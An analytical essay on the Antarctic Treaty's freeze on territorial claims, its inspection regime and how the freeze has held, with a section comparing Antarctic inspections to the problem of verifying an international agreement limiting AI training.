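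Article IV binds only the treaty's parties. Pakistan, which did not join until 2012, sent an expedition to the Norwegian sector between 1991 and 1993 and put up small huts there. Article X requires the parties to make "appropriate efforts", within the limits of the UN Charter, to see that nobody acts against the treaty's principles, but it does not specify those efforts. The parties have also agreed that if an outside state makes a claim, they will consult one another and invite that state to join. Beck concedes that this is vague, but thinks pressure from a group that includes the major powers would have considerable influence.

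### Paragraph 1: three positions that cannot all be right

A government that found paragraph 2 acceptable might still have refused to sign, for fear that signing would look like a concession. Paragraph 1 prohibits interpreting anything in the treaty as any of three kinds of concession.

Subparagraph (a) covers claims that states have already made. The seven claimant states did not renounce theirs by signing.

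Subparagraph (b) covers bases of claim, like those the United States and the Soviet Union had each reserved. No party renounces or diminishes any basis "which it may have". The word "may" let Australia sign without conceding that Bellingshausen's voyage had given the Soviet Union anything. A basis can come from the activities of a state's nationals as well as the state's own, which suited the United States because it had encouraged private explorers to make claims for it.

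Under subparagraph (c), the treaty does not prejudice any party's recognition or non-recognition of another state's right, claim or basis of claim. Belgium, Japan and South Africa, which claimed nothing, could go on rejecting the seven claims. The claimants needed this protection too, because they disagree among themselves. According to Arpi and colleagues, Australia, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom recognize one another's claims. Argentina and Chile accept that each has rights and say they only need to settle the boundary between them. Argentina and Australia do not recognize each other's claims, although the two sectors lie on opposite sides of the continent.

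If Australia owns its sector, the United States is wrong to say that nobody does. Paragraph 1 leaves that disagreement unresolved and only limits what anyone may infer from the treaty. Both governments can accept this limit because each can truthfully say that signing does not mean it agrees with the other. In *The Evolution of the Antarctic Treaty System*, the American diplomat R. Tucker Scully described the result as agreeing to disagree.

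Each side can therefore interpret the same event in its own way. When American scientists open a laboratory in Australia's sector, the United States can hold that anyone may do so on unowned land, while Australia can regard them as visitors it admitted by ratifying the treaty. Claimants likewise say that they exercise their sovereignty when they agree to apply new rules for the continent in their sectors. Portella Sampaio (2019) argues that the treaty favoured activities that could fit several understandings of authority. Science is one such activity, provided the parties don't ask who gave permission for it.

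The seven states therefore did not give up their claims in 1959, but it is easy to think they did, because a government describing the treaty at home tends to present its own side. Herman Phleger, who had led the American delegation, told a Senate committee in 1960 that the United States kept jurisdiction over its citizens in Antarctica "by virtue of recognizing that there is no sovereignty" there. The treaty left this American view intact without adopting it. A 1989 Australian parliamentary report took the opposite view, that in Australian law Australia's sector is Australian territory in every way, with the same status as Norfolk Island. Beck also quotes an American tour leader who called Antarctica the only unowned place on the planet, which is what visitors usually hear.

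Alfred van der Essen, who negotiated the treaty for Belgium, called Article IV "legal acrobatics" that poorly conceal an internal contradiction, and the Australian lawyer Gillian Triggs wrote of a "purgatory of ambiguity". They are right that the article contains a contradiction, but without one the twelve governments would have had no common text to sign. A more serious objection is that it doesn't help answer questions that depend on who owns the land. One such question, which the drafters knew of in 1959, is who may put a person on trial.

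### Jurisdiction by nationality

In most of the world, a state may try anyone who commits a crime in its territory. In Antarctica, a claimant would apply its own law to everyone in its sector, while a state that recognizes no claims would insist on trying its own people. Article VIII resolves this conflict for the observers whom governments send to inspect stations, the scientists they exchange between expeditions, and the staff who accompany either group. They answer only to their state of nationality for anything they do in Antarctica in the course of their functions.

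The claimants made a concession in Article VIII. An American inspector who breaks Argentine law while inspecting an Argentine base answers only to American courts, even though Argentina regards the land as its own territory. Argentina could accept this because a non-prejudice clause in the same article keeps the exemption from affecting any party's position on jurisdiction over everyone else.

Everybody else includes most of the people on the continent, such as pilots, cooks, mechanics, tourists and scientists working at their own country's stations. Suppose that a Chilean mechanic injures a Briton on the Antarctic Peninsula at 60° west, where three territorial claims overlap. Chile could claim jurisdiction because the mechanic is Chilean and because it regards the place as Chilean. Britain and Argentina could each claim jurisdiction because they also regard the place as their own. Article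 VIII does not rank these claims to jurisdiction. The states concerned must consult immediately and seek a solution acceptable to all of them.

The gap has mattered less in practice than it might have. Beck finds that claimants formally keep a territorial approach but increasingly regulate activities by nationality, as non-claimants do. Under paragraph 2, a claimant does not weaken its claim by choosing not to try foreigners. Tourism has strained the arrangement most, because many tourist ships fly the flags of countries that have not joined the treaty.

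### Consensus, and why states still build stations

The Consultative Parties, the treaty members that take part in decisions, make new rules for Antarctica at regular meetings. Their number has grown from twelve to 29. Under Article IX, a measure takes effect only when all the Consultative Parties entitled to attend the meeting have approved it. This protects the freeze, because Argentina can block a measure that would treat its sector as common property, and the United States can block one that would imply that Argentina owns it. Without this rule, a majority could have gradually weakened a claim through successive regulations.

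Consensus also makes the arrangement slow to extend. Scully observes that the treaty left out some possible activities, and that its compromise on sovereignty did not cover them. The parties have had to negotiate a new compromise for each new subject, such as fishing or minerals, and Beck doubts that any general formula could make these negotiations unnecessary.

The original twelve have a permanent seat at these meetings. A country that joins later has one only while it shows its interest in Antarctica through "substantial scientific research activity". The treaty gives setting up a station and sending an expedition as examples. Poland qualified in 1977, followed by West Germany, Brazil and India.

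In the game, a station therefore still benefits the government that builds it, but not at a rival's expense. If research and a seat at the treaty's meetings are together worth 4 to a government, it will build a station that costs 3, even though the station wins no title. Its neighbour is no worse off and doesn't need to build one in response. The pressure to build also falls away after the first station, because a country with five has the same single veto as a country with one.

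Governments do compete for influence, though it is harder to measure than votes. After about fifteen years of level funding, Britain raised the British Antarctic Survey's budget by more than 60 per cent in 1982–83, the year of the Falklands War. Beck thinks science was the government's only meaningful way to show a stronger commitment to the region. Article IV removed the legal reason for this kind of spending but not the political ones.

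### How a party could change the treaty or leave it

Article XII has two procedures for changing the treaty. Under one, the Consultative Parties can amend it at any time if they all agree, and the amendment comes into force once every one of them has ratified it. Other parties then have two years to ratify, and those that do not are treated as having withdrawn.

The second procedure is a review conference of all the parties, which any Consultative Party has been able to call since 23 June 1991. The conference can approve an amendment by a majority that includes a majority of the Consultative Parties, but the amendment takes effect only after every Consultative Party ratifies it. If that hasn't happened within two years, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later.

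The treaty contains no other way to withdraw. A government that wants to escape the freeze must first get a majority at a conference to approve some amendment, and it cannot withdraw if no amendment wins a majority. It must then wait for ratification to fail, give notice, and wait for the notice to take effect. This takes at least four years from the end of the conference, which is long enough for the other parties to respond.

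The treaty has no end date. According to Beck, Argentina and Chile refused to let the text include a statement that the arrangement would last indefinitely, because they thought this would qualify their rights. This omission may help explain the mistaken belief that the treaty had a thirty-year term. Bernhardt (1975), in *Sovereignty in Antarctica*, wrote of the imminent "equinox" of the treaty's "envisaged duration". He seems to have expected it to end in 1991, with 1976 as its midpoint, but it stayed in force after that date.

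### The mining ban and the year 2048

Many people now make a similar mistake about the Protocol on Environmental Protection, signed in Madrid in 1991, by concluding that its ban on mineral activity, or even the whole treaty, ends in 2048. The Protocol prohibits all activity relating to minerals except scientific research. It came into force in January 1998, and under Article 25 any Consultative Party may request a review conference once fifty years have passed. The World Economic Forum (2018) quoted this clause accurately but then wrote that in 2048 the parties could reject the ban and start stripping the continent of its minerals.

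The Antarctic mining ban has no expiry date, and no review happens automatically in 2048, according to the Australian government's page *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. Until 2048, lifting the ban requires the agreement of every Consultative Party. After that, any one Consultative Party can force a meeting, but an amendment there needs the support of a majority of the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. It comes into force only after all 26 of those states have ratified it. The ban also stays in place until a binding set of rules on mining is in force. Those rules must safeguard the positions of claimants and non-claimants under Article IV, so the freeze on claims is meant to continue even if the ban is lifted.

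Governments have tried to correct the belief that the mining ban expires in 2048. In 2016 the Consultative Parties unanimously adopted a resolution, proposed by the United States, to keep the ban as a matter of highest priority. Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctic* (2016) reported that the resolution was partly a response to news stories about a 2048 expiry. The parties' Helsinki declaration of 2023 repeated the correction.

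The South African news site Daily Maverick (2024) fairly objects that official reassurance can go too far, since the mining ban is open to challenge at any time after 2048 and a single state can start the process. Daily Maverick (2025) added that American negotiators had insisted on a right to withdraw. If a conference adopts an amendment that has not come into force three years later, any party may give notice and leave the Protocol after two more years. A state that wanted to mine could therefore free itself from the ban in the 2050s, if a conference had first adopted some amendment. It would still be a party to the Antarctic Treaty, and under Article IV it could not gain territory by mining.

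### What claimants go on doing

"Freeze" was the negotiators' own word, and Beck records others, such as "suspension" and "moratorium". These terms describe the article's legal effect but are misleading about how claimants behave. Claimants still pass laws for their sectors and issue stamps that show them. Argentina has put up name plates announcing *Antártida Argentina*, stamped tourists' passports, opened a school, held weddings and moved families to its bases. When Emilio de Palma was born at its Hope Bay base in January 1978, Argentina celebrated him as a citizen of Argentina and the Antarctic. Chile opened a family settlement in 1984.

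Article IV forbids none of this, but some officials have described it in ways that contradict paragraph 2. An Argentine publication of 1981 said that such activities contribute to the country's "legitimate aspirations to sovereignty". An Australian government department wrote in 1988 that maintaining Australia's claim requires continuous and effective occupation. Under paragraph 2, no occupation after June 1961 can support or maintain a claim. Arpi and colleagues conclude that sovereignty is as live an issue as it was in the 1950s. That seems right about what governments care about, but it overstates the danger, because a new base no longer obliges a rival to respond.

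Part of the explanation is domestic, since voters in Argentina and Chile learn that these sectors belong to their country. Another part is insurance in case the treaty ends. Arpi and colleagues expect that the parties would then argue over the claims as they stood in 1961, as the drafters intended. Beck reports a different prediction, that Argentina and Chile would want some return on what they had invested since 1961. Read literally, paragraph 2 would still exclude acts done while the treaty was in force as a basis for claims, but a government that had just abandoned the treaty might not feel bound by it.

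The station game can include this doubt as *p*, the chance that a later court or conference would count what states built under the treaty. A station would be worth 5*p* in title and cost 3, so a state should build for title only if *p* is above 0.6, whether or not its rival builds. A ceremony that costs 0.1 and might be worth 1 is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.1. Governments that trust Article IV fairly well will therefore rarely build an expensive base for the sake of title, but they will keep making inexpensive gestures such as printing stamps. The family settlements fit this account less well, since they must cost far more than a ceremony and add little to research. Argentina and Chile may have trusted the freeze less than the others did, or cared more about the audience at home.

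## Demilitarization and inspection, and what checking an AI pact would take

Under Article IV, building a station could not support a territorial claim, but the article did not stop a government from using a station for war. A Soviet station in Australia's sector could still hold missiles, even though it gave the Soviet Union no title to the land. The treaty therefore contains two prohibitions, in Articles I and V, and Article VII gives states the right to check that others comply.

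### What the treaty prohibits

Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as military bases and fortifications, manoeuvres, and tests of any type of weapon. In *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, a paper for the think tank CSIS, William Muntean warns against reading these examples as the limits of the ban. Muntean, a former diplomat who led an American inspection in 2020, thinks the words "peaceful purposes only" also prohibit hostile uses that nobody would call a military measure.

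Article I of the Antarctic Treaty allows military personnel and equipment if they support research or serve another peaceful purpose. The governments needed this exception because their armed forces owned many of the ships and aircraft that could reach the continent. As a result, soldiers at a station are not in themselves a violation, and an inspector has to find out what they are doing there.

Article V prohibits nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, but states may still use reactors to power stations or ships. *Peaceful Purposes Only*, a newspaper report printed the day after the signing, gives the article's second sentence, under which the rules of any later international agreement on nuclear energy would also apply in Antarctica. This let the drafters ban what worried them in 1959 and leave room for stricter rules to be negotiated later.

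The freeze made the bans possible, and according to Muntean it was also why the claimants insisted on both articles. Under the treaty they could not keep foreigners out of their own sectors, and they did not want anyone to threaten their homelands from there.

### Inspectors who need nobody's permission

Under Article VII, only Consultative Parties may name observers. Each party's observers must be its own nationals, and it gives their names to the other Consultative Parties. The article gives each observer "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica". All stations, installations and equipment must be open to them, as must ships and aircraft where they load or unload. Consultative Parties may also observe any area from the air. Every party to the treaty must give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans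 to bring.

No international agency carries out Antarctic inspections. The treaty has a secretariat in Buenos Aires, but NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* notes that no administrative body oversees how parties carry it out. Each government chooses its own inspectors and draws its own conclusions. The United States insisted on the right to inspect alone because it had found multinational inspections difficult during the Korean War. The 2015 editorial *Failing to learn from inspections* says inspections were originally meant to ensure that neither superpower could militarize its stations, especially by installing ballistic missiles.

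Access this broad would have been hard to agree on without the freeze. Before 1959, if American inspectors had asked Australia's permission to visit a Soviet station in its sector, they would have seemed to recognize its claim. If they had gone without asking, Australia might have weakened its claim by staying silent. Under Article IV, neither government's conduct affects the claim, so the inspectors can go without asking. In 2020 the American team visited three stations on the Ross Sea, in New Zealand's sector, without telling New Zealand. Muntean considers this a useful demonstration that a claim cannot obstruct an inspection.

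A non-prejudice clause attached only to inspection, like the one on jurisdiction in Article VIII, might have been enough for this purpose. But a claimant would have had little reason to accept foreign inspectors while any foreign station could still weaken its territorial claim.

### Sixty years of visits

New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at the American stations at McMurdo and the South Pole. The United States followed in 1964 with a tour that included two Soviet stations. Secretary of State Dean Rusk instructed the team to remember that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative, and that American policy was to keep relations that way. The United States and other governments then published their findings. Inspections were less likely to look like accusations because they started early and included friends as well as rivals.

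The Americans also hoped the inspections would be useful for arms control elsewhere. Their negotiator, Herman Phleger, told the Senate that they would give practical experience that might help with treaties on nuclear testing, surprise attack and disarmament, which Moscow was then unwilling to accept. The inspections only partly served that purpose. *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* finds that American officials first justified the Antarctic rules as an isolated case, soon saw uses for them elsewhere, and later drew on them only in broad terms because regional differences limited closer copying.

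Muntean's CSIS paper gives a total of 60 inspections between 1961 and February 2020. An Australian inspection in December 2023 and an American one in January 2026 bring it to at least 62. The United States has carried out the most, but Muntean's figures differ. The CSIS paper lists 17 American inspections by 2020, while *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean 2026) describes the one in January 2026 as the sixteenth. The difference may depend on whether he counted the two joint inspections with Russia in 2012.

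By 2020, Britain had inspected 138 sites, more than any other country, in only eight inspections. Claimants, with Australia the main exception, mostly inspect their own sectors, where they have ships and want to know what other countries are doing. Only two of the British inspections went outside the British claim, and Argentina and Chile had never inspected outside theirs. The Soviet Union opposed inspections in general, which probably made it reluctant to carry them out in Antarctica. China, which became a Consultative Party in 1985, had inspected twice by 2020, in 1990 and 2015.

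The 2020 American inspection shows how a visit works. In December 2019 the United States gave the other parties the names of its inspectors but not their destinations. It warned the South Korean, Italian and Chinese stations about 36 hours before the team reached the first of them, as a courtesy and for safety. The team saw every part of the three stations and found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. The Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel, as Article I allows. China had been building its station on Inexpressible Island since 2017 without completing the final environmental evaluation that the parties require. The Americans urged China to complete it, and China did so in October 2021.

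In January 2026 American inspectors made an unannounced visit to Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, in the sector Australia claims. According to the Russian news agency TASS, in *Инспекция из США ознакомилась с работой антарктической станции Прогресс*, five observers spent more than three hours at Russia's Progress station. They looked at the laboratories, the radio room and the power and water systems, and asked about the overland convoys that supply Vostok station, deep in the interior. The Russian polar institute that runs Progress called the mood friendly and said the inspection had confirmed compliance. That is the inspected party's own account, but the visit is still notable because it took place when relations between the two governments were otherwise so poor.

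### What the inspectors miss

Inspectors visit some Antarctic sites often and others rarely. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*, nobody had inspected France's Dumont d'Urville station for 28 years when Australian observers arrived in December 2023. Russia's Molodezhnaya station had no ground inspections between 1983 and 2020, though Australians observed it from the air in 2010. By contrast, Australian and American teams both inspected the Chinese site on Inexpressible Island in early 2020.

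The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) records a discussion among governments about why some stations had not been inspected since the environmental protocol came into force in 1998. France cited the cost and the difficulty for countries without their own ships and aircraft. Others mentioned the need for inspectors who speak the station's language. Australia noted that many of the uninspected stations were small and open only in summer, and thought it sensible to spend limited resources on large ones. That is reasonable if the worry is pollution, but less reassuring if the worry is concealment, because a government with something to hide might prefer a small station.

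Advance notice was supposed to keep the parties informed between inspections, and since 2012 they have exchanged it through an online system. By 2023 only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties had filed a report in each of the previous ten years, and China had filed none between 2017 and 2022. Almost no party reported its military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires it.

Missing reports make suspicions harder to settle. Alexander Gray, a former White House national security official, told the newsletter China Decoded that the administration believed China was militarizing some bases and had undeclared military staff there, but he offered no evidence. A full Chinese declaration would not prove him wrong, but it would give inspectors a list to compare with the people they find at a base.

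Equipment with both civil and military uses is a harder problem, because an inspector can learn little by looking at it. A ground station for satellite navigation helps glaciologists measure the movement of ice, but better navigation signals also help armed forces guide missiles. Telescopes and satellite antennas raise similar questions. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from the Polish government-funded research centre OSW, concludes that China's Antarctic research facilities play an important role in its rivalry with the United States in space. An inspector can record where an antenna points, but not who uses its data in Beijing. The same doubt applies to American and European equipment.

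Inspectors also have little reach at sea. Muntean writes that they may enter any ship, but Article VII covers ships only at points of loading and unloading, and Article VI preserves every state's rights on the high seas. Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport?* (2026) describes a case outside inspectors' reach. In May 2026 Russia reported to the other parties that its research vessel *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky* had carried out seismic surveys off the unclaimed sector and in the Bellingshausen Sea during the 2024–25 season. Tracking data placed the ship in the Baltic all season, and the Estonian Navy had said it never left Russian waters.

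Daily Maverick infers that the ship broadcast a false position while it looked for oil and gas, which the environmental protocol prohibits. The mismatch between the records is strong evidence that the tracking data was faulty. The purpose of the voyage is less certain, since Russia calls the work scientific research, which the protocol permits, and geologists use the same seismic methods as oil companies. Journalists, not inspectors, found the mismatch by comparing Russia's own report with public records, so even late and incomplete notification gave outsiders something to check.

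Antarctic inspections have been better at finding objects than at establishing purposes. They can therefore check a ban on missiles, but not a ban on prospecting that allows geology, because prospecting and geology differ mainly in purpose. Much of what an AI pact might restrict would be hard to check for the same reason.

### Why openness cost so little in Antarctica

An inspector who sees enough to be sure a rival is keeping its promise may also see things that would help defeat that rival. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified this trade-off between transparency and security. Two governments can agree on inspection only if some level of access proves compliance and still protects their secrets. If proof requires more openness than either can safely allow, they may be unable to make an agreement even when both want one.

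*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security arrangements and finds that governments balanced inspection against secrecy differently in each. Under START I, a treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors could stay permanently at certain missile plants and check every vehicle large enough to carry a restricted item. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections. The United States rejected one proposal for checking compliance with it, partly because the proposal would have exposed companies' proprietary information. A vaccine laboratory may hold valuable secrets unrelated to weapons, and an inspector cannot rule out weapons without seeing some of those secrets.

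In Antarctica, the need for proof hardly conflicted with the need for secrecy. Proof was simple because the ban on weapons was complete, so an inspector who found one missile had found a violation and did not need to know its range or how its guidance worked. Secrecy mattered little because the stations held weather instruments and food, and the treaty already required scientists to share their results. In 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to let Americans enter any Soviet building in Antarctica, while it refused inspection of its weapons at home. This is the best evidence that having less to hide made inspection easier to accept, since the Soviet Union distrusted the United States equally in both places.

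An AI laboratory is closer to the vaccine plant. Its most valuable asset may be a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The methods used to make it may fit into a few pages of code, and a foreign inspector who understood those pages could remember them. An AI pact therefore needs either evidence that inspectors can collect without access to the weights or code, or a way for them to examine these without taking away secret information.

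### What an AI inspector would need to see

One of the more detailed plans for such checks is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that believes superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop further progress towards such systems. Few governments would accept that aim today, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist. But a government that wanted a weaker pact, such as one that only required notice of large projects, could use many of the same checks.

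The checks begin with chips because training an advanced model requires thousands of specialized ones, which are expensive and come from very few suppliers. As MIRI's *Summary* of the draft explains, Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory. Finding those already sold would be harder, and the draft relies on sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. States would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings.

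The limit on chips follows from a limit on computation. Researchers measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would need about a week to reach the approval threshold and about two years to reach the prohibited level. A hidden cluster of 1,600 chips could reach the prohibited level in about a week.

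Given these figures, occasional visits would not be enough. A missile silo is still there when an inspector arrives, but a training run may already have ended, leaving only a file. If a data centre carries out one forbidden seven-day run in a year, a single inspection on a random day has about a 2 per cent chance of catching it in progress, and twelve random inspections have about a 21 per cent chance. Inspections as infrequent as those in Antarctica, where some stations have gone decades between visits, would be useless here. Under the MIRI draft, monitors would supervise data centres continuously, partly on the model of the cameras and sensors that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps at nuclear sites.

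The draft allows chips to run existing models, so monitors would first have to establish whether chips are doing that or training a new model. One method is to limit how fast chips exchange data, since large training runs need very fast connections between them. If monitors could not verify what a building's chips were doing, the state would have to shut the building down.

For a training run between the two limits, a developer would report its code, data and expected computation to an international technical body. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run, and the body could examine the model at intervals and pause the training. To prevent theft, the draft relies mainly on having staff examine the material in person at the developer's secure site, under supervision and with a record of what they saw. Scher and colleagues still list leaks of sensitive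 information among the plan's risks.

The technical body could also test finished models, mainly to decide whether the limits on training were still low enough. It could share summaries of the results but would keep the details secret by default, because a description of what a model can do may help someone who wants to do it.

| What inspectors check | What it could prove | What it could expose |
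|---|---|---|
| Chips | How large a training run a state could carry out | The size and location of its computing, including any for military use |
| Data centres | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Who uses the building and for what |
| Training runs | Whether a run stays within the agreed limits | Code, data and training methods |
| Test results | Whether a model has abilities that the parties fear | The same abilities, and the model's weaknesses |

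The first two rows are closest to Antarctic inspection, because counting chips or measuring network traffic reveals little about how a model works. Governments would resist the last two, which would also bring the dispute over political values into inspections. A Chinese developer's training data might show which subjects the company had removed to satisfy the regulator, and an American developer's might show choices that Beijing considers ideological. An American official who approved the Chinese training run might seem to have approved the censorship too.

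Inspectors in Antarctica can enter a station without taking a position on who owns the ground, and AI inspectors would need to be able to check a training run without taking a position on the values in dispute. Their approval would have to mean only that the run met the agreed technical limits. The parties would also have to keep inspectors from using their access to collect evidence for the dispute over values, since a government that expected them to do so would not let them in.

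### Whether forbidden research looks any different

Sceptics think that compliance with an AI pact could not be checked. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a free-market think tank in Washington, was written before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. It supports talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms but opposes any binding limit. It mainly argues that inspectors could not tell a research programme that complies with an AI treaty from one that violates it. Naval treaties could limit the tonnage of battleships, but the number of parameters (weights) in a model is a poor measure of what it can do. A side that complied would therefore fall behind one that cheated.

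The R Street Institute supports this with two precedents. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934 and began building without limits, after the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

The naval case is weak evidence about verification. Japan left openly, so its rivals knew that the limits no longer bound it, and they would have learned nothing more from better inspection. The case is a warning about how much notice a treaty should require before a party may leave. The Soviet programme is much closer to the sceptics' worry, but the convention had no inspectors to deceive. The programme shows what can happen when a treaty on a technology with civil uses relies on trust. Nobody could test whether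 inspectors would have found the laboratories, partly because the United States objected to exposing company secrets.

Scher and colleagues answer the point about tonnage by proposing to count computation instead of parameters, since computation depends on chips that are costly, specialized and hard to make in secret. On this view, a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP looks different from a permitted one because it needs more chips for longer. This seems right for large training runs, at least while a few companies supply the chips.

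Better algorithms and data let developers train a more capable model with the same computation, so a limit that holds back dangerous systems one year may not do so a few years later. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed limit, and a later developer might match it within the limit. The draft agreement would therefore let the technical body lower the thresholds. In an emergency, the body's director could lower them alone for up to thirty days, after which the United States and China would have to agree. The draft also prohibits some research, including work on methods that would sharply reduce the computation needed.

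The sceptics' case is strongest on this last prohibition. A researcher who wants to train medical models more cheaply, which the draft might permit, could run much the same small experiments as one who wants to evade the limit on large ones. Neither needs a data centre, so inspectors could not tell them apart by counting chips, and reading their code would expose what companies and governments most want to protect. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on interviews, whistleblowers and national enforcement agencies to monitor research.

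Such sources have exposed violations before. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which international inspectors found violations. But in both cases the work had gone on for years before anyone outside learned of it. That delay might be tolerable for a weapon that takes a decade to build, but it is much less so for a method that a developer could use within months.

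Governments could respond by promising only what they can check. A limit on very large training runs, or a duty to announce them, needs evidence about chips and electricity, which rivals can share without revealing many secrets. A ban on lines of research is harder to check because it needs evidence about people's intentions. Under the MIRI plan, the United States and China would start with the easier promises. They would track their own chips, give each other notice of major training runs and test methods of verification together before they accepted limits. The Antarctic record suggests that each government would need its own means of checking these notices from the beginning, such as satellite images and electricity data, because most Consultative Parties failed to file complete reports even when they had little to conceal.

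## How the freeze has held since 1961

No party has left the Antarctic Treaty since it came into force in June 1961, and none has announced a new territorial claim. Any Consultative Party has been able to call a review conference since 1991, but none has. The freeze on territorial claims and the parties' ability to make new decisions could each fail without the other, though people who cite this record as proof that the treaty has lasted tend to treat them as the same thing. The freeze has survived a war between two claimants, a lawsuit and a round of claims to the seabed, but over the past decade the parties have found it much harder to agree on new rules.

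### War between two claimants

On 2 April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, which Britain governed and both countries claimed. The war lasted ten weeks and killed about 900 people. Both countries were Consultative Parties, and their Antarctic sectors overlapped on the Peninsula.

The fighting in the 1982 Falklands War stayed just outside the treaty area, which begins at 60° south. Argentine forces seized South Georgia, at 54° south, as well as the Falklands. On 20 June, after the Argentine surrender in the Falklands, British forces removed an Argentine party from Southern Thule in the South Sandwich Islands, about 60 kilometres north of the boundary. Neither side attacked a base south of it. Tony Press and Bruno Arpi, in a chapter of *Antarctica as a Model for Global Peace* (Werner, Cavalcanti and Aguas, 2025), write that neither government used its Antarctic claim to advance its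 position in the war. Scientific exchanges continued, and both governments took part in negotiations over a convention on Antarctic mining.

Argentina and Britain left each other's Antarctic bases alone during the Falklands War in 1982, although Argentines had fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay in 1952, when the two countries were at peace. One explanation is that, under Article IV, capturing a base could no longer win title to the land. But the southern winter was also beginning, both navies were needed further north, and a base on the Antarctic Peninsula would not have helped either side hold the Falklands.

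Britain and Argentina both stayed in the treaty through the Falklands War of 1982, but this is only limited evidence that the freeze was strong. Until 1991 a party had no procedure for withdrawing on its own, so either government would have had to repudiate the treaty to leave it. They could have stopped attending meetings, but they did not. Britain's main response in Antarctica was to increase its research budget in 1982–83, a form of competition the treaty allows.

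### A Japanese whaling company in an Australian court

The next test came from a campaign group rather than a government. *When is a Whale Sanctuary Not a Whale Sanctuary?* (Mossop, 2005) explains that Australia claims an exclusive economic zone off its Antarctic sector, a belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles wide in which a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. Australian law made the zone part of a whale sanctuary. Japan does not recognize Australia's claim to the land, so in its view the sea there has no coastal state and is open to everyone.

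In 2004 Humane Society International asked the Federal Court of Australia to stop Kyodo Senpaku, which ran Japan's whaling fleet, from killing whales in the sanctuary. The company had no office in Australia, so the group needed the court's permission to serve the papers in Japan. The judge, James Allsop, asked the Attorney-General for his views. According to Environmental Law Australia's *Japanese Whaling Case*, the Attorney-General replied that letting the case proceed would cause a diplomatic incident, and Allsop refused permission in 2005.

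The Australian government maintains that its Antarctic sector is Australian territory in every way, yet, with good reason, it advised its own court against applying Australian law to foreigners there. The Japanese legal scholar Ikeshima warned that enforcing domestic law against foreign ships in Antarctic waters could end the "self-restraint" among the treaty's parties.

In 2006 an appeal bench overruled Allsop and let the case proceed. On 15 January 2008 the court declared that the company had broken Australian law and ordered it to stop. The company ignored the order, and in 2015 the court fined it a million Australian dollars for contempt. No Australian authority ever seized a whaling ship.

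Under paragraph 2 of Article IV, the judgment could not strengthen Australia's title, and the government's failure to enforce it could not weaken that title. But the article does not prohibit a claimant from arresting foreigners. If the Australian navy had boarded a Japanese ship, Japan would have had to respond, whatever the effect on title. Australia avoided that quarrel by not enforcing the judgment. Article IV made such restraint easier, because a claimant lost nothing by it, but did not require it. The article also did not bind the campaign group that brought the case, which wanted to protect whales and had no reason to care about the freeze.

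In 2010 the Australian government instead sued Japan at the International Court of Justice under the international whaling convention, to which both countries belonged. In 2014 the Court found that Japan's whaling programme did not qualify as scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke its permits. The Court did not need to decide who owned the nearest coast. *National Encounters with the International Court of Justice*, which compares this case with the applications Britain filed against Argentina and Chile in 1955, finds that of the six countries involved, only Britain was willing to let the Court rule on sovereignty. Japan stopped whaling in Antarctic waters in 2019. The Australian judgment still stands, and nobody has tested what would happen if an Australian government tried to enforce one like it.

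### Filing claims to the seabed

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has exclusive rights to the resources of its continental shelf, the seabed that extends its land territory under water. If the shelf extends more than 200 nautical miles from the coast, the state has ten years after ratifying to submit evidence to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, a body of scientists. Australia's deadline was November 2004.

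If Australia left out the seabed off its Antarctic sector, other states might later argue that it had missed its chance to claim it. Including the seabed might lead them to accuse Australia of enlarging its claim, which Article IV prohibits. Article IV should have protected Australia if it left the seabed out, but the deadline for seabed submissions came from a different treaty with different parties, and Australia could not be certain that they would agree.

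Australia told the other Antarctic parties in 2002 that it was collecting data on the continental shelf off its Antarctic claim, and some of them objected. It replied that the law of the sea obliged it to file, and that a state's right to its shelf comes with the land, so describing the shelf adds nothing to an existing claim. A non-claimant could answer that land without a sovereign has no coastal state, so there is no shelf to claim. After two years of diplomacy, Australia filed evidence for the whole area and asked the commission not to examine the Antarctic part for the time being. In its covering note, it cited Article IV and the special status of Antarctica.

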